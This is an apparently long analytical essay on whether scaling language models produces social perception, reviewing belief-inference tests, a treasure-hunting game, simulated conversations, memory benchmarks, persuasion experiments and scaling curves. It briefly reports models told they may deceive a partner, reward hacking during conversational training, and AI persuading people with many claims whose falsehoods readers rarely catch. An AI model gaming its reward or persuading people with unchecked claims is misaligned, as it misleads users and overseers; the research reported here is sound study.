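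This reply does not work as well for the rewritten stories about social blunders. Any clue to what the speaker knew came from what she said, and GPT-4 changed its answers in the right direction, as people did. When the story gave no clue, GPT-4 was unsure much more often than people were, which is a sensible response. A pattern flexible enough to explain these results would be hard to distinguish from an imperfect ability to infer beliefs.

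The interpretation that models are partly competent fits the most results. It explains why Claude could correct itself about Jake's box, why o1 improved with more reasoning, and why models that failed on transparent containers were often missing a fact about seeing. It is also the easiest interpretation to defend, because it is compatible with almost any mixture of successes and failures. Testing it would require predicting which errors a larger model will stop making.

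The evidence for real inference comes mainly from the newest models, specifically from GPT-5's results on the standard stories and from the games. None of these studies tested GPT-5 or a later model on the 192 balanced items, so nobody has shown that its true-belief scores are as high as its false-belief scores. Human-level performance is also less demanding than the objections sometimes assume, since adults got about one in six of those items wrong. A model could make some errors and still match them, but it would have to match them on both true-belief and false-belief stories.

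All of the stories leave out a difficult part of social perception, which is working out what someone has seen. The model reads that Ed didn't see the keys move. In the café, an observer has to see where the man was looking to work out that he didn't notice the woman reaching for her coat. On video, the models that Huynh and colleagues tested were much worse than people at judging what two people were both attending to. Even a model that reasons perfectly about beliefs could get the man's belief wrong because it misjudged what he saw.

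## Remembering people and taking part in interaction

A waiter who approaches the quarrelling couple in the café changes the situation he is trying to understand. If he asks whether everything is all right and the man looks away, he has to decide at once whether to ask again. In most tests of social perception, the model is in the position of an observer at the next table, and doing well there does not guarantee that it would do well as the waiter. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), models that score well on written tests of social reasoning do not necessarily do well when they have to pursue a goal in conversation.

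### Acting on a belief

*Belief Without Behavior* (Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf, 2026) tested whether models can turn beliefs about a partner into actions. Two agents, both played by the same model, share a virtual room with two boxes, one of which contains money. One agent, Marie, knows which box has the money, and her partner has to find out. In each of ten rounds, both agents can move, turn and change their facial expression. In rounds 3, 6 and 9, the partner also asks Marie a question. After the last round, the box nearer to the partner opens.

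Marie either helps her partner or competes with him. The researchers also varied whether she was supposed to take his beliefs into account. When she competes, she should mislead him if she considers what he will conclude, but otherwise walk towards the money and reveal where it is.

| Marie's role | Considers her partner's beliefs | Expected result | PCM-LLM's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps | No | Right box | 90% |
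| Helps | Yes | Right box | 84% |
| Competes | No | Right box | 92% |
| Competes | Yes | Wrong box | 70% |

The scores show how often PCM-LLM's trials ended in the expected result. This system, from the same research group, combines a language model with a hand-built module for tracking beliefs and choosing actions. The researchers also tested 11 open multimodal models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, 50 times in each condition. None did reliably better in any condition than 50%, which the researchers treated as chance. Three of the models hardly moved, so usually neither box opened, which counted as a failure.

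The study does not count how often a correct belief led to the right action, but its example trials show that it did not always do so. In one, Marie was helping, and Qwen3-VL with 8 billion parameters had her say correctly that the money was in the light box. The partner acknowledged this, then took his only step towards the dark box. In another, the 4-billion-parameter version was supposed to mislead the partner but told him the truth three times. He agreed but walked to the wrong box anyway, which counts as a successful deception under the scoring rule.

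Larger models were not steadily better. The 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 were more likely than the 4-billion versions to favour one box regardless of where the money was. The 14-billion version of InternVL3.5 was the best of the multimodal models at making Marie move and look towards the money when she was helping, but her partner's choices were almost unrelated to these signals.

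Some of these failures are not social. To walk to a box, a model has to convert its position into commands such as "left forward", and if it gets this wrong, it will fail even if it has understood Marie perfectly. In the deception condition, the researchers told Marie only that she "may mislead" a partner she dislikes, so a model that stayed honest was not disobeying. But the models also failed when Marie was helping. Yan and colleagues did not test people, closed models or models with more than 15 billion parameters. Their results are good evidence that small open models can state a fact about the room and still not act on it, but little evidence about the leading models.

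### Simulated conversations

Conversation is easier for a language model because every action can be a sentence. *SOTOPIA* (Zhou and Zhu, 2023) introduced an environment in which two agents play characters with private goals. In one scenario, Mia wants more room and sunlight for her tomatoes, while Isabella wants to keep the squash plants that are spreading into their shared space. On each turn, a character can speak, gesture, act or leave. A judge, usually another model, then rates the characters on seven scales. The scales, listed in *SOTOPIA-π* (2024), include whether each character achieved their goal, stayed believable, kept secrets and preserved the relationship.

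In *SocialRL* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 achieved 69.0% of its goals on average across four partners, by the judge's ratings. The best of the small models, which the researchers had trained for such conversations, reached 59.6%. GPT-5.5 scored 57.0% with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as its partner and 78.9% with another copy of itself, so a SOTOPIA score partly measures the other speaker. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that weaker agents also made their partners do worse in the original experiments.

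Model judges are another source of error. Goel and Zhu (2025) read through long series of conversations in *LIFELONG-SOTOPIA* and found that GPT-4 had rated their believability too highly. It had overlooked characters who repeated sentences or went on talking after both had got what they wanted. Goel and Zhu gave the judge a checklist of eight such faults and took 5 points off a 10-point score for each one. A newer judge may be more careful, but a model's rating of a conversation is still not the same as a person's.

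### Keeping track of a person

People often suggest that models would understand others better if they had more memory, just as it helps a waiter to remember the couple from last week. Of the three kinds of memory distinguished earlier, only a longer context window and a store of notes could tell a model about a particular person. Goel and Zhu compared these two by having the same pair of characters meet 40 times. In one version, the models received full transcripts of all their earlier meetings. In the other, they received a summary of 200 to 300 words for each meeting, covering what had happened, the negotiating tactics the characters had used and what there was to learn about the other character.

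When given full transcripts, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1 became less believable and achieved less as the meetings went on. They confused their own character with the other one, and their current goal with earlier ones. The transcripts fit within their context windows, so a larger window would not have solved the problem. When given summaries instead, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 had nearly perfect scores throughout.

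However, a character could do well in most of these meetings without remembering anything. Goel and Zhu therefore wrote five scenarios that could only go well if the characters used what they had learned before. The models' goal scores fell sharply, even with summaries, while people's scores held up. The summaries may have left out the facts that mattered, so we can't tell whether the models had poor summaries or failed to use good ones. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. Even so, the experiment separates two benefits of a memory store. The summaries clearly kept irrelevant history out of the way, but they didn't enable the models to use relevant history.

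Other tests are longer, but their tasks are often simpler. LongMemEval, as described in *Hindsight is 20/20* (2025), has 500 questions about past conversations. The shorter version covers about 50 sessions and 115,000 tokens, and the longer one covers about 500 sessions and 1.5 million tokens. Some questions test whether a model detects that a fact has changed, such as a person's address. *BeliefShift* (2026) argues that LongMemEval and similar tests still treat a person's beliefs, preferences and opinions as fixed, and proposes a test of whether models can follow them as they change.

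A system that simply stores what people say has trouble with changing preferences. Suppose someone says in January that she loves a certain director, then finds each new film of his a little more tiresome over the next few months, but never says that she no longer likes him. If the software searches for the saved sentence most similar to "Which film should I watch?", it may well retrieve the one from January. The model needs to detect the trend, which no single sentence states. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) builds simulated histories in which preferences change this way, from 155 sessions per person in the smallest version to 1,991 in the largest.

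PersonaMem, another test, requires models to track how a preference changes and apply it in a new situation (*Beyond Memory Construction*, 2026). Its developers tested 15 models, along with methods that look up earlier passages, and concluded in *Know Me, Respond to Me* (2025) that truly personal responses remained difficult, especially in new situations and over long contexts. More elaborate memory systems do not always help. *MemOps* (2026) cites a test that requires systems to track what each speaker in a group conversation believes. In that test, looking up old passages could match systems that had learned what to store, perhaps because those systems discarded useful cues when saving the conversation.

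None of this amounts to reading a person better. A waiter who remembers that the man always goes quiet before he apologises might take his silence tonight as a good sign. *A-MBER* (2026) points out that LongMemEval and similar tests do not directly check whether a model can use shared history to interpret what someone feels now. A model could therefore answer all 500 LongMemEval questions correctly and still mistake the man's silence for anger.

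More memory therefore helps less than one might expect. A model needs some record of past interactions, but the older models did worse with the complete record, and a selection from it helped them. If newer models can make that selection inside a long context window, without separate software, that will support the wide reading of "scaling alone".

### Persuading people

Models already do better than people at one kind of interaction, persuading someone by text. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), either a human or an AI model tried to change each participant's mind about a British policy question in a text chat. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the chat, and nobody told them whether their partner was human.

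The models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, shifted opinion by 8.2 points more than members of the public did, 5.9 points more than professional canvassers and 4.6 points more than elite debaters. The debaters, who included four world champions, had researched the questions for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. After about eight more hours studying the AI that had beaten them, they still trailed it by 4.1 points.

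The AI's lead disappeared when the researchers limited it to about the debaters' message length and speed. A debater's message averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, whereas the AI without these limits produced 294 words almost at once. With them, it did exactly as well as the coached debaters and made only about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, down from 37. Across all the groups of humans and models, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. The number of accurate claims accounted for 75%, and people mostly couldn't tell which claims were false.

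In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a chat about something else, talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence. Neither effect was detectable after about four and a half months. In the opinion experiments, AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a median of ten months, by which time the effect of human persuaders was too small to detect.

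This social skill is superhuman but narrow. The model changes a stranger's stated opinion, or gets a small donation, by giving information in writing. It does not need to see the other person's face, remember them or work out what they privately believe. It can persuade someone by listing 37 facts without identifying which one worked. People rated the AI as more empathetic than the canvassers, but that does not show that it understood them. Hackenburg and colleagues also warn that the AI's advantage over human strangers may not extend to friends, doctors or others whom people already trust.

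The result also does not show that scale produced the skill. Two years earlier, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) had 24 language models of very different sizes write 720 messages about American politics, and measured the messages' effect on 25,982 people in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*. Persuasiveness rose roughly with the logarithm of model size, so each tenfold increase in size added about the same amount. The leading models of the time were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size.

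The larger models' advantage seemed to come from writing coherently and staying on topic. Once a model always does both, it can't gain more from them, which would explain why the curve flattens. But those experiments tested single messages, while the newer ones used conversations, where a larger model may have more chances to use its knowledge. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) also reports that the right post-training let a small open model match or beat a much larger one at persuasion. Persuasion is therefore better evidence for the wide reading than for the narrow one.

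### Does a model have to take part in order to learn?

Some researchers think that models lack social understanding because of how they learn. In *Social Neuro AI*, Bolotta and Dumas (2021) reject the idea that scaling up models, data and computation is enough. They criticise AI research for treating intelligence as the product of a solitary thinker and social behaviour as a side effect. They start from the psychologist Cecilia Heyes's view that children build theory of mind through interaction with other people rather than being born with it. They also draw on Michael Tomasello, who traces infants' special social abilities to sharing attention and intentions with others.

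Neuroscience studies add evidence that taking part in an interaction differs from watching one. Leonhard Schilbach and colleagues argued in 2013 that neuroscience had neglected interaction, which they called the field's "dark matter". Studies by Dumas and colleagues found that brain activity differs between interaction and social perception, and that it depends on a person's role. When two people spontaneously imitated each other's hand movements, their brain activity also became synchronised. If social understanding comes from taking part, a model that only reads or watches what others have done will not gain it by reading and watching more.

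The first premise is weaker than it looks. Heyes and Tomasello agree that interaction matters, but Tomasello regards the infant's abilities as adaptations for life in a cultural group, which suggests that children already have some of them when they begin to interact. Even if every child learns by taking part, other kinds of learners might not have to. The brain studies show that interaction and observation differ in adults, but not that people could never learn one from the other. Synchronised brain activity could also result from two people doing the same thing at the same time, rather than cause them to understand each other.

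A defender of scale can reply that models learn from other people's participation. Their training text includes an enormous number of conversations, and predicting the next line of an argument requires some grasp of how people respond to an insult or an apology. But a transcript can't show what would have happened if the speaker had said something else. A child who grabs a toy and sees her friend cry can ask for it next time and compare the results.

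For the treasure game, Yan and colleagues fine-tuned two InternVL models to copy individual moves recorded from PCM-LLM. Both became worse at helping, and neither learned to follow its partner's signals. The researchers suggest rewarding the final result instead, so that a model would learn from the consequences of a whole sequence of moves.

Wang and colleagues trained small models with reinforcement learning that rewarded both the steps and the result, in conversations rather than the treasure game. A second model scored each remark on six qualities, such as whether it advanced the speaker's goal and whether it was attentive to the partner. The last remark also earned a reward based on how the whole conversation turned out. The following figures show how far the models achieved their goals with Qwen3.5-35B as the partner.

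| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | 32.1% | 58.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 44.6% | 56.7% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 55.0% | 61.0% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 55.0% | 63.6% |
| GPT-5.5, for comparison | 75.3% | – |

The smallest model gained most, and after training it did better than the untrained models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. None of them matched GPT-5.5, which Wang and colleagues did not train. Its lead could come from size, better data or OpenAI's post-training, so the table does not show that this training can replace scale.

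A model can even practise without a separate partner. Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *One Model, All Roles*, had a 7-billion-parameter model play both characters in SOTOPIA and rewarded it according to GPT-5's ratings of each. In conversations with an untrained copy of itself, the trained model did better on the qualities it had been rewarded for, and improved even more on some it had not, especially seeking compromise. This would fit with practice teaching a general skill, but GPT-5 also judged the unrewarded qualities, so the model may partly have learned what GPT-5 rates highly. Jiang and colleagues also had trouble with reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what the score is meant to measure.

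These experiments answer part of the participation argument. A language model can improve by acting and learning from the results, without a body or a new architecture. But its partners and judges were also models, so the experiments do not show that it learned to deal with people. Simulated partners may be more patient, more explicit about their feelings and easier to satisfy than the couple in the café. To test whether the training helps with people, researchers would have to let people talk to the trained and untrained versions and report how well each understood them.

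If Bolotta and Dumas are right, scaling alone in the narrow sense is unlikely to be enough, because more text of the same kind gives a model no practice at interacting. Scaling in the wide sense could still be enough, because it can include interactive training.

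## The argument that scale is enough, and the measured scaling curves

A defender of scaling can accept that children learn about people by dealing with them and still deny that a model has to. People have already written down and filmed an enormous amount of their social life, and a large enough model might learn what it needs from that record. The argument has four premises:

1. A model's prediction error falls predictably as developers add parameters, data and computation.
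2. Text and video made by people carry the traces of social life, such as quarrels, apologies, lies and misunderstandings, along with what people did next.
3. A model can predict this material well only if it represents what people feel, want and believe.
4. A model that has learned to do this can use the skill to perceive people it has never come across before.

The conclusion also depends on how far prediction error can fall. A model could learn a little about people with each improvement in prediction and still run out of training data before it matches the median adult at social perception.

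### Where the argument comes from

Sutton (2019) makes the historical case for scaling in *The Bitter Lesson*. He finds the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers built their own knowledge of the subject into their programs, which helped at first. Then progress slowed, and a more general method using far more computation overtook those programs. The program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to give programs a human understanding of the game.

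Sutton thinks developers should not build in simple ideas about space, objects or multiple agents either. But his lesson would support a new kind of network that made good use of more computation just as well as it supports language models. Chess and Go also have rules that determine who has won, so a program can play against itself and learn from every result. An observer in the café has no comparable way to check whether he was right about why the woman turned away.

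The best-known defence of the idea that learning to predict text can lead to understanding people is *Do Large Language Models Understand Us?*, an essay by Agüera y Arcas (2022), a vice president at Google Research. He reasons that to stay consistent, a speaker must model the listener, who will notice contradictions, and the listener's model of the speaker. A network that learns to continue conversations well would have to learn some of this too. He suggests that learning complex sequences may be what makes other abilities possible, including theory of mind.

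His evidence comes from conversations with LaMDA, a Google chatbot that had only ever processed text. In one, he described Alice leaving her glasses in a drawer and Bob secretly hiding them under a sofa cushion. LaMDA answered that Alice would look in the drawer. This is the plot of the classic false-belief test, and he didn't try a version in which Alice watches Bob, so the answer is weak evidence. His physical examples are harder to explain by a familiar plot. When he wrote that he had dropped a bowling ball on a bottle "and it broke", LaMDA took "it" to mean the bottle, and when he changed the sentence to a violin dropped on a bowling ball, LaMDA took "it" to mean the violin.

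Agüera y Arcas also cites Helen Keller, who was blind and deaf but wrote vividly about colours, using what other people had said about them. Pink, for example, made her think of a baby's cheek. Her case is good evidence that language can partly replace a missing sense. However, Keller had touched a cheek, while LaMDA had no senses to connect with its words. Agüera y Arcas expected developers to add images, sound and video, and saw no serious obstacle. They have since done so, which makes his position a defence of scaling in the wide sense.

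Sutton rejects the step from prediction to understanding. In the 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that language models learn what a person would say, not what will happen. Patel objected that a model will readily predict a user's reply if asked. Sutton answered that this isn't a real prediction, because the model won't change when the reply turns out to be different. He is right about a model in use, whose parameters normally stay fixed, but his point is weaker for training, which corrects a model that gave the real reply in a transcript too low a probability.

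Laboratory leaders make a broader claim about scale. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told Patel (2026), in *Dario Amodei*, that he still holds his 2017 hypothesis that progress depends mostly on a few things, including the amount of computation, the quantity and quality of data, the length of training and an objective that keeps working at larger scale. He also believes that reinforcement learning improves with scale as the first stage of training does. Under his hypothesis, developers can change both the data and the objective, so it supports only the wide reading. It is also about ability in general, and someone could accept it for mathematics and programming but doubt it for reading faces.

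### Does error on social tasks fall with scale?

Ziems and colleagues tested the first premise on tasks that involve people. Their 85 models had 0.2 to 12 billion parameters, and training each one took 10^18 to 10^20 operations. For each amount of computation, the researchers tried different model sizes and kept the best one, then fitted a line to the results.

The models had to predict behaviour, life outcomes and opinions. For behaviour, they had to predict the next choice of a person taking part in a psychology experiment. For life outcomes, they were given an American's survey answers since 1986 and had to predict the same person's answer in 2019, for example how often they talked on the telephone with friends, neighbours or relatives. For opinions, they had to predict how a group of people of the same country, sex, age, education, class, religiosity and type of settlement would divide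 over a question in the World Values Survey.

Error fell on all three. The table below shows how much of the variation in error is explained by computation, and what the researchers estimate further gains would require. For those estimates, they also used the 35 larger models to work out how error relates to accuracy.

| What the models predicted | Variation in error explained by computation | Estimated cost of a further gain |
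|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 97% | 40 times the computation to go from 72% to 90% correct on one experiment |
| Life outcomes | 88% | Over 1,000 times the computation to go from 65% to 70% correct |
| Opinions | 85% | 83 times the computation to predict opinions in Myanmar almost perfectly |

A high percentage in the middle column means the error fell regularly, but not necessarily fast. The error for life outcomes fell regularly, yet raising accuracy by five percentage points would take a thousand times the computation. Ziems and colleagues expect accuracy to stop at about 77% however large the models get. That limit may come from the task rather than the models, because nobody can foresee everything that will happen to a person between two surveys. The researchers did not ask people to make the same forecasts, so we can't tell whether 65% is already better than a person would do.

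The estimate for Myanmar is probably too optimistic. The researchers measured the distance between the predicted and real division of opinion, where zero is a perfect match. The best of the 35 models scored 0.48, and the estimate extends a straight line from there to zero. But the error can't fall below zero, so the curve has to flatten first. If the error instead followed a power law with an exponent of 0.25, 83 times the computation would only reduce it to about 0.16. Some groups may also have had as few as 30 respondents to a question, and even a model that predicted the whole population's opinions exactly would typically miss their answers by about 0.05 if the question had four options.

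Long extrapolations can still work. William Held, one of the researchers, predicted the error of a 25-billion-parameter model to within 0.2%, using training runs at least 300 times smaller. He was predicting general error, though, and accuracy at simulating people may not follow. Ziems and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of 45 models by Hu and colleagues, in which gains in simulating behaviour diminished among larger models.

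These tests measured how well models simulate people from text, not how well they perceive them. The models received a written description and assigned probabilities to a short list of answers. A model could predict how many elderly Canadians say that family is very important and still be unable to tell from a photograph that a woman is upset. The results do show that a network can learn something about how people think and choose purely by predicting web text. Models that predicted Canadian opinions well also tended to do well on tests of everyday common sense, and the link with programming ability was much weaker.

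### Where larger models did not improve

On eight of the behaviour experiments, about a third, Ziems and colleagues don't expect scale alone to improve the answers. The table compares some of these with two experiments where scaling worked.

| Experiment | Variation in error explained by computation | Variation in accuracy explained by error |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between options with unrelated payouts | 97% | 61% |
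| Choosing products from reviews | 57% | 86% |
| Learning new tasks without forgetting old ones | 82% | 8% |
| Choosing between risky gambles | 57% | 1% |
| Choosing between options with related payouts | 0% | 75% |

In the experiment where people had to learn new tasks without forgetting old ones, more computation lowered the models' error, but models with lower error were hardly more accurate. In the experiment with related payouts, a person who found that one option paid well could infer something about the others. More computation did not lower the models' error at all in that experiment. The researchers suggest that people make this inference using rules of thumb that the models don't share.

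In the experiment with gambles, people's choices show risk aversion, for example when they prefer a guaranteed £40 to an even chance of £100. Larger models did not match these choices better than smaller ones. One possible reason is that a person's attitude to risk can vary from one session to the next, as earlier research had found. If so, the curve is flat partly because people's choices have little consistent pattern to predict, and a person guessing a stranger's choices might do no better.

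The models might also have failed to infer the task from the prompt. To check this, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on transcripts of the experiments. After fine-tuning, larger models did reliably better than smaller ones on two experiments that had already scaled well, but not on four of the five that had scaled worst, including the gambles and the related payouts. This makes the prompt an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out that the ability appears in models larger than 8 billion parameters.

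The first premise therefore holds for average error but fails for some skills. Consistent with this, larger models did better on the belief stories overall but worse when the character's belief was true, and gains in the persuasiveness of single messages shrank as models grew. Forecasting a social perception skill from scale requires a scaling curve for that skill.

### What a flat curve can mean

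A skill may stop improving as models grow because the models are already good at it or because they are stuck below the highest possible score. Researchers can tell which only if they know what that score is. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) found both kinds of flat curve in the same 21 models.

In one experiment, the models rated how strongly each of 751 English nouns related to 14 aspects of experience, such as colour, emotion, social life and the movement of one's own body. They used a scale from 1 to 7, as people had in an earlier study. In another experiment, the models listed four properties or associations for each of 293 abstract nouns. Another model sorted these into social, emotional, sensory or motor, and purely verbal associations. Given "quarrel", for example, a person might write "shouting" or "a tight stomach", while a model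 might write "dispute".

The scores below are correlations with human answers. For the lists, a high score means a model gives many social associations to the same words people do.

| Model | Social ratings | Sensory ratings | Motor ratings | Social associations in lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | 0.58 | −0.09 | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 0.81 | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.36 |
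| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.71 | −0.16 | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.38 |

The social ratings rise with size among the smallest models and then level off at about 0.8, although Chlapanis and colleagues describe them as essentially flat across sizes. The researchers put the human ceiling for all 14 aspects together at about 0.89 in one place and 0.78 in another. A social score of 0.8 is high by either figure, and the curve seems to be flat because the models are already good.

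Scores for the social associations in the lists are also flat, but here the models have room to improve, since none of the 21 scored above 0.46 and the ceiling is 0.97. The models came from different companies but resembled one another more than they resembled people. Averaged over all four kinds of association, the best model scored 0.37, and the largest Gemma model scored lower than the smallest.

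These results support part of the claim that predicting text requires a model of people. A network that learns mainly from text can learn which words people connect with social life, and it can report this when asked. But the associations it generates on its own differ from people's. Two Gemma models contained the social information but did not use it as people do. The researchers found internal features in both that rose and fell with people's social ratings, and when they amplified such a feature, the model listed more social associations.

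Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that scaling and text-based training alone are unlikely to close this gap. Their evidence is good for models as developers release them, and a second experiment with different words gave much the same result. But most, and perhaps all, of these models had been through post-training, which might cause some of the gap. Ziems and colleagues avoided post-training in their own study because it tends to make a model's answers less varied than people's. The models also did fairly badly on concrete nouns, where the best scored 0.53 against a ceiling of 0.92, so some of the gap may have little to do with abstract or social ideas.

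The results for sensory ratings support the scaling argument better. Gemma's score rose from −0.09 to 0.70 and Llama's from −0.16 to 0.73, so the larger models had learned much more about which words people connect with colours, sounds and textures. But scores on the motor ratings did not improve steadily with size. They ranged from −0.06 to 0.69 across all 21 models, and some of the leading models were among the worst.

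This matters for the claim that the skill will transfer to perceiving people, because people judge interactions partly by how bodies move. If models learned little about movement from text, they would have to learn it from video. However, neither experiment tested perception, and a model that misjudges how strongly "adventure" relates to moving one's own body might still recognise a person running. The gaze experiments did test perception, so they are better evidence that social knowledge from text doesn't automatically help a model to see. In those experiments, multimodal models trained on enormous amounts of text still tended to judge gaze by the head instead of the eyes.

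### The record of hard benchmarks

Models have overcome many other failures, which makes the ones described so far less worrying for defenders of scaling. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a player can work out the rules of unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. People can solve all of these environments. ARC Prize Foundation (2026), which runs the test, reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that the best leading model scored 0.5% when the test came out in March. The foundation reported in *Claude Opus 5* that the model of that name scored 30.2% in July.

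On 3 September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the foundation's standard harness, the software that presents the environments to a model and passes on its moves. The foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model scored 99.9% on the same day with a harness that uses features OpenAI designed for managing what stays in the model's context. The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models.

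Scores in mathematics rose similarly. When Epoch AI released the hardest level of its FrontierMath test in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. In September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version with somewhat fewer problems.

A claim made in March 2026 that language models could not learn the rules of an unfamiliar world would have been mostly wrong within six months. We should be as careful about claiming that models cannot follow a person's gaze or notice a brief glance. None of the social tests described earlier included GPT-6 Astra, so some of the failures may already be out of date.

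The same record is weak evidence for scaling alone in the narrow sense, because the leading models differ in much more than size. Between the two ARC-AGI-3 scores, changing the harness added 37 points without changing the model's parameters.

It is also uncertain whether social perception will follow the same course. A program can check whether a player has completed an environment or whether the answer to a math problem is correct, so developers can train models on a very large number of attempts. To check whether a model has understood why someone fell silent, developers have to ask that person, who may not know or may not say. Some social questions have checkable answers, such as whether two people had met before or which object a person was looking at. If success depends on checkable answers, models should improve on those questions first.

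### Limits on data

Even where error falls regularly with scale, developers need enough data to continue. The estimate for life outcomes starts from Yi 1.5, the best model in that test. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a training run with a thousand times as much computation as Yi's would need a model of about 2.5 trillion parameters and about 50 trillion tokens. That is 14 times as much text as Yi had, for an estimated gain of five percentage points.

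The total amount of training text also matters less than what the text is about. Ziems and colleagues counted the names of large cities in a billion-token sample of their training text. Ten Canadian cities came up 27,107 times, and ten cities in Myanmar came up 761 times. Among the 35 larger models, general ability explained 60% of the variation in how well they predicted opinions in Canada, but only 8% for Myanmar and 6% for Pakistan. Developers could therefore make their models much better at standard tests without making them much better at predicting what people in Myanmar think.

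Yet in the controlled comparison, the error for Myanmar fell steadily as computation increased. The results may differ because the 35 models owed part of their general ability to extra data on subjects such as mathematics and programming, which contains little about Myanmar, whereas the controlled models learned from more of the same web text. If so, scaling up ordinary text helps with rarely described people, but slowly, because most of the added text is about other people. The same would apply to social cues that people seldom write down, such as where someone is looking.

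In a 2026 interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton said that language models show how much a method can gain from more computation, but that they depend on human knowledge and the internet is finite. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models. His business partner Khurram Javed added that such a system can also use human culture as part of its experience, if it keeps learning afterwards.

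One of the interviewers asked whether developers could make up for the shortage with synthetic data, which programs generate. Sutton called this a mistake and used social perception as his example. He said he cared what the investors in the room were thinking and could not learn that from synthetic data. Javed objected that human experts still have to decide which synthetic data are good. When the interviewer pointed out that some companies train self-driving cars mostly in simulation, he replied that engineers had to keep correcting the simulation against real roads.

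Small models improved when they practised on simulated conversations, which are a kind of synthetic data about minds. However, other models judged the results, so the process lacked the correction against reality that Javed describes. Sutton's objection is strongest for what a particular person is thinking at a particular moment, because data made in advance cannot contain that. A model can still learn general patterns from such data, as a person does from novels, and then apply them to the person in front of it using what it sees and hears.

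Developers can also collect more real data, such as video of ordinary life and conversations in which people say afterwards what they meant. Patel suggested to Sutton that language models could be the starting point for systems that learn from experience. Sutton agreed that this is possible in principle, but said that researchers who start from human knowledge have always become locked into it. That is a prediction about researchers, and a single successful system would refute it. Such a system would count as a success for scaling in the wide sense if it kept the same basic architecture and learned through further training, but not if it needed a new way of updating its parameters while in use, as Sutton and Javed expect.

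## LeCun's argument that language models cannot reach human level

While Sutton objects that language models do not learn from their own experience, Yann LeCun objects mainly to what they learn to predict. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's equivalent of the Nobel Prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on deep learning, the technology behind today's neural networks. After twelve years at Meta, he left to build an alternative to language models at his company, AMI Labs, with a reported $1 billion from investors (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). He now has a financial interest in the argument, but he was making it long before he had the company.

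### What LeCun claims

In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with the Google executive James Manyika, LeCun says that machines will eventually be as intelligent as people in every domain. In posts from May 2022, which *Human Level AI* (2022) reproduces, he called scaling up "necessary but not sufficient". He thought researchers were still missing some fundamental concepts and didn't know how many, so nobody could predict how long human-level AI would take.

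That year he also set out his alternative in a position paper, "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence". The paper aims for machines that learn more like animals and humans, can reason and plan, and act on objectives of their own, as quoted in Wollowski's (2024) teaching slides of the same title. It sketches such a system but doesn't present a working one. In a ZDNET interview about the paper (*Meta's AI guru LeCun*), he compared himself to someone who says we need to build rockets and knows the basic principles but can't give the details.

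LeCun has made a weaker and a stronger claim about language models. In May 2025 he said that "just scaling up" language models would not produce human-level AI (Language Log, *AMI not AGI?*). He went further in an April 2026 lecture, saying that the industry was counting on language models to reach human level and calling this "complete BS" (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). Someone could accept the first claim but reject the second, for example if they expect a language model to reach human level once developers add video, reinforcement learning and a memory. To defend the second claim, LeCun has to show that additions like these will not be enough.

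He also rejects the term artificial general intelligence (AGI). He told Manyika that people who use it usually mean human-level AI, but that human intelligence isn't general. Evolution gave us the abilities that were useful for our survival, and a $30 gadget can beat us at chess. He prefers "advanced machine intelligence" (AMI), meaning the kind of intelligence that animals and people have, not necessarily at a human level.

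Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected that the brain is general in the sense that it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. LeCun and his co-authors replied in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) that people have limited time and memory, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They also cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no single learning method works best on every problem. Both points may be right, but neither is evidence about whether a language model could match people, since understanding the couple in the café doesn't require solving every possible problem.

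LeCun sees human intelligence as a collection of specialised skills. If he is right, a machine could reach human level at one skill long before it does at another. A language model could, for example, infer beliefs as well as people do and still be unable to drive a car.

### Training text and a child's vision

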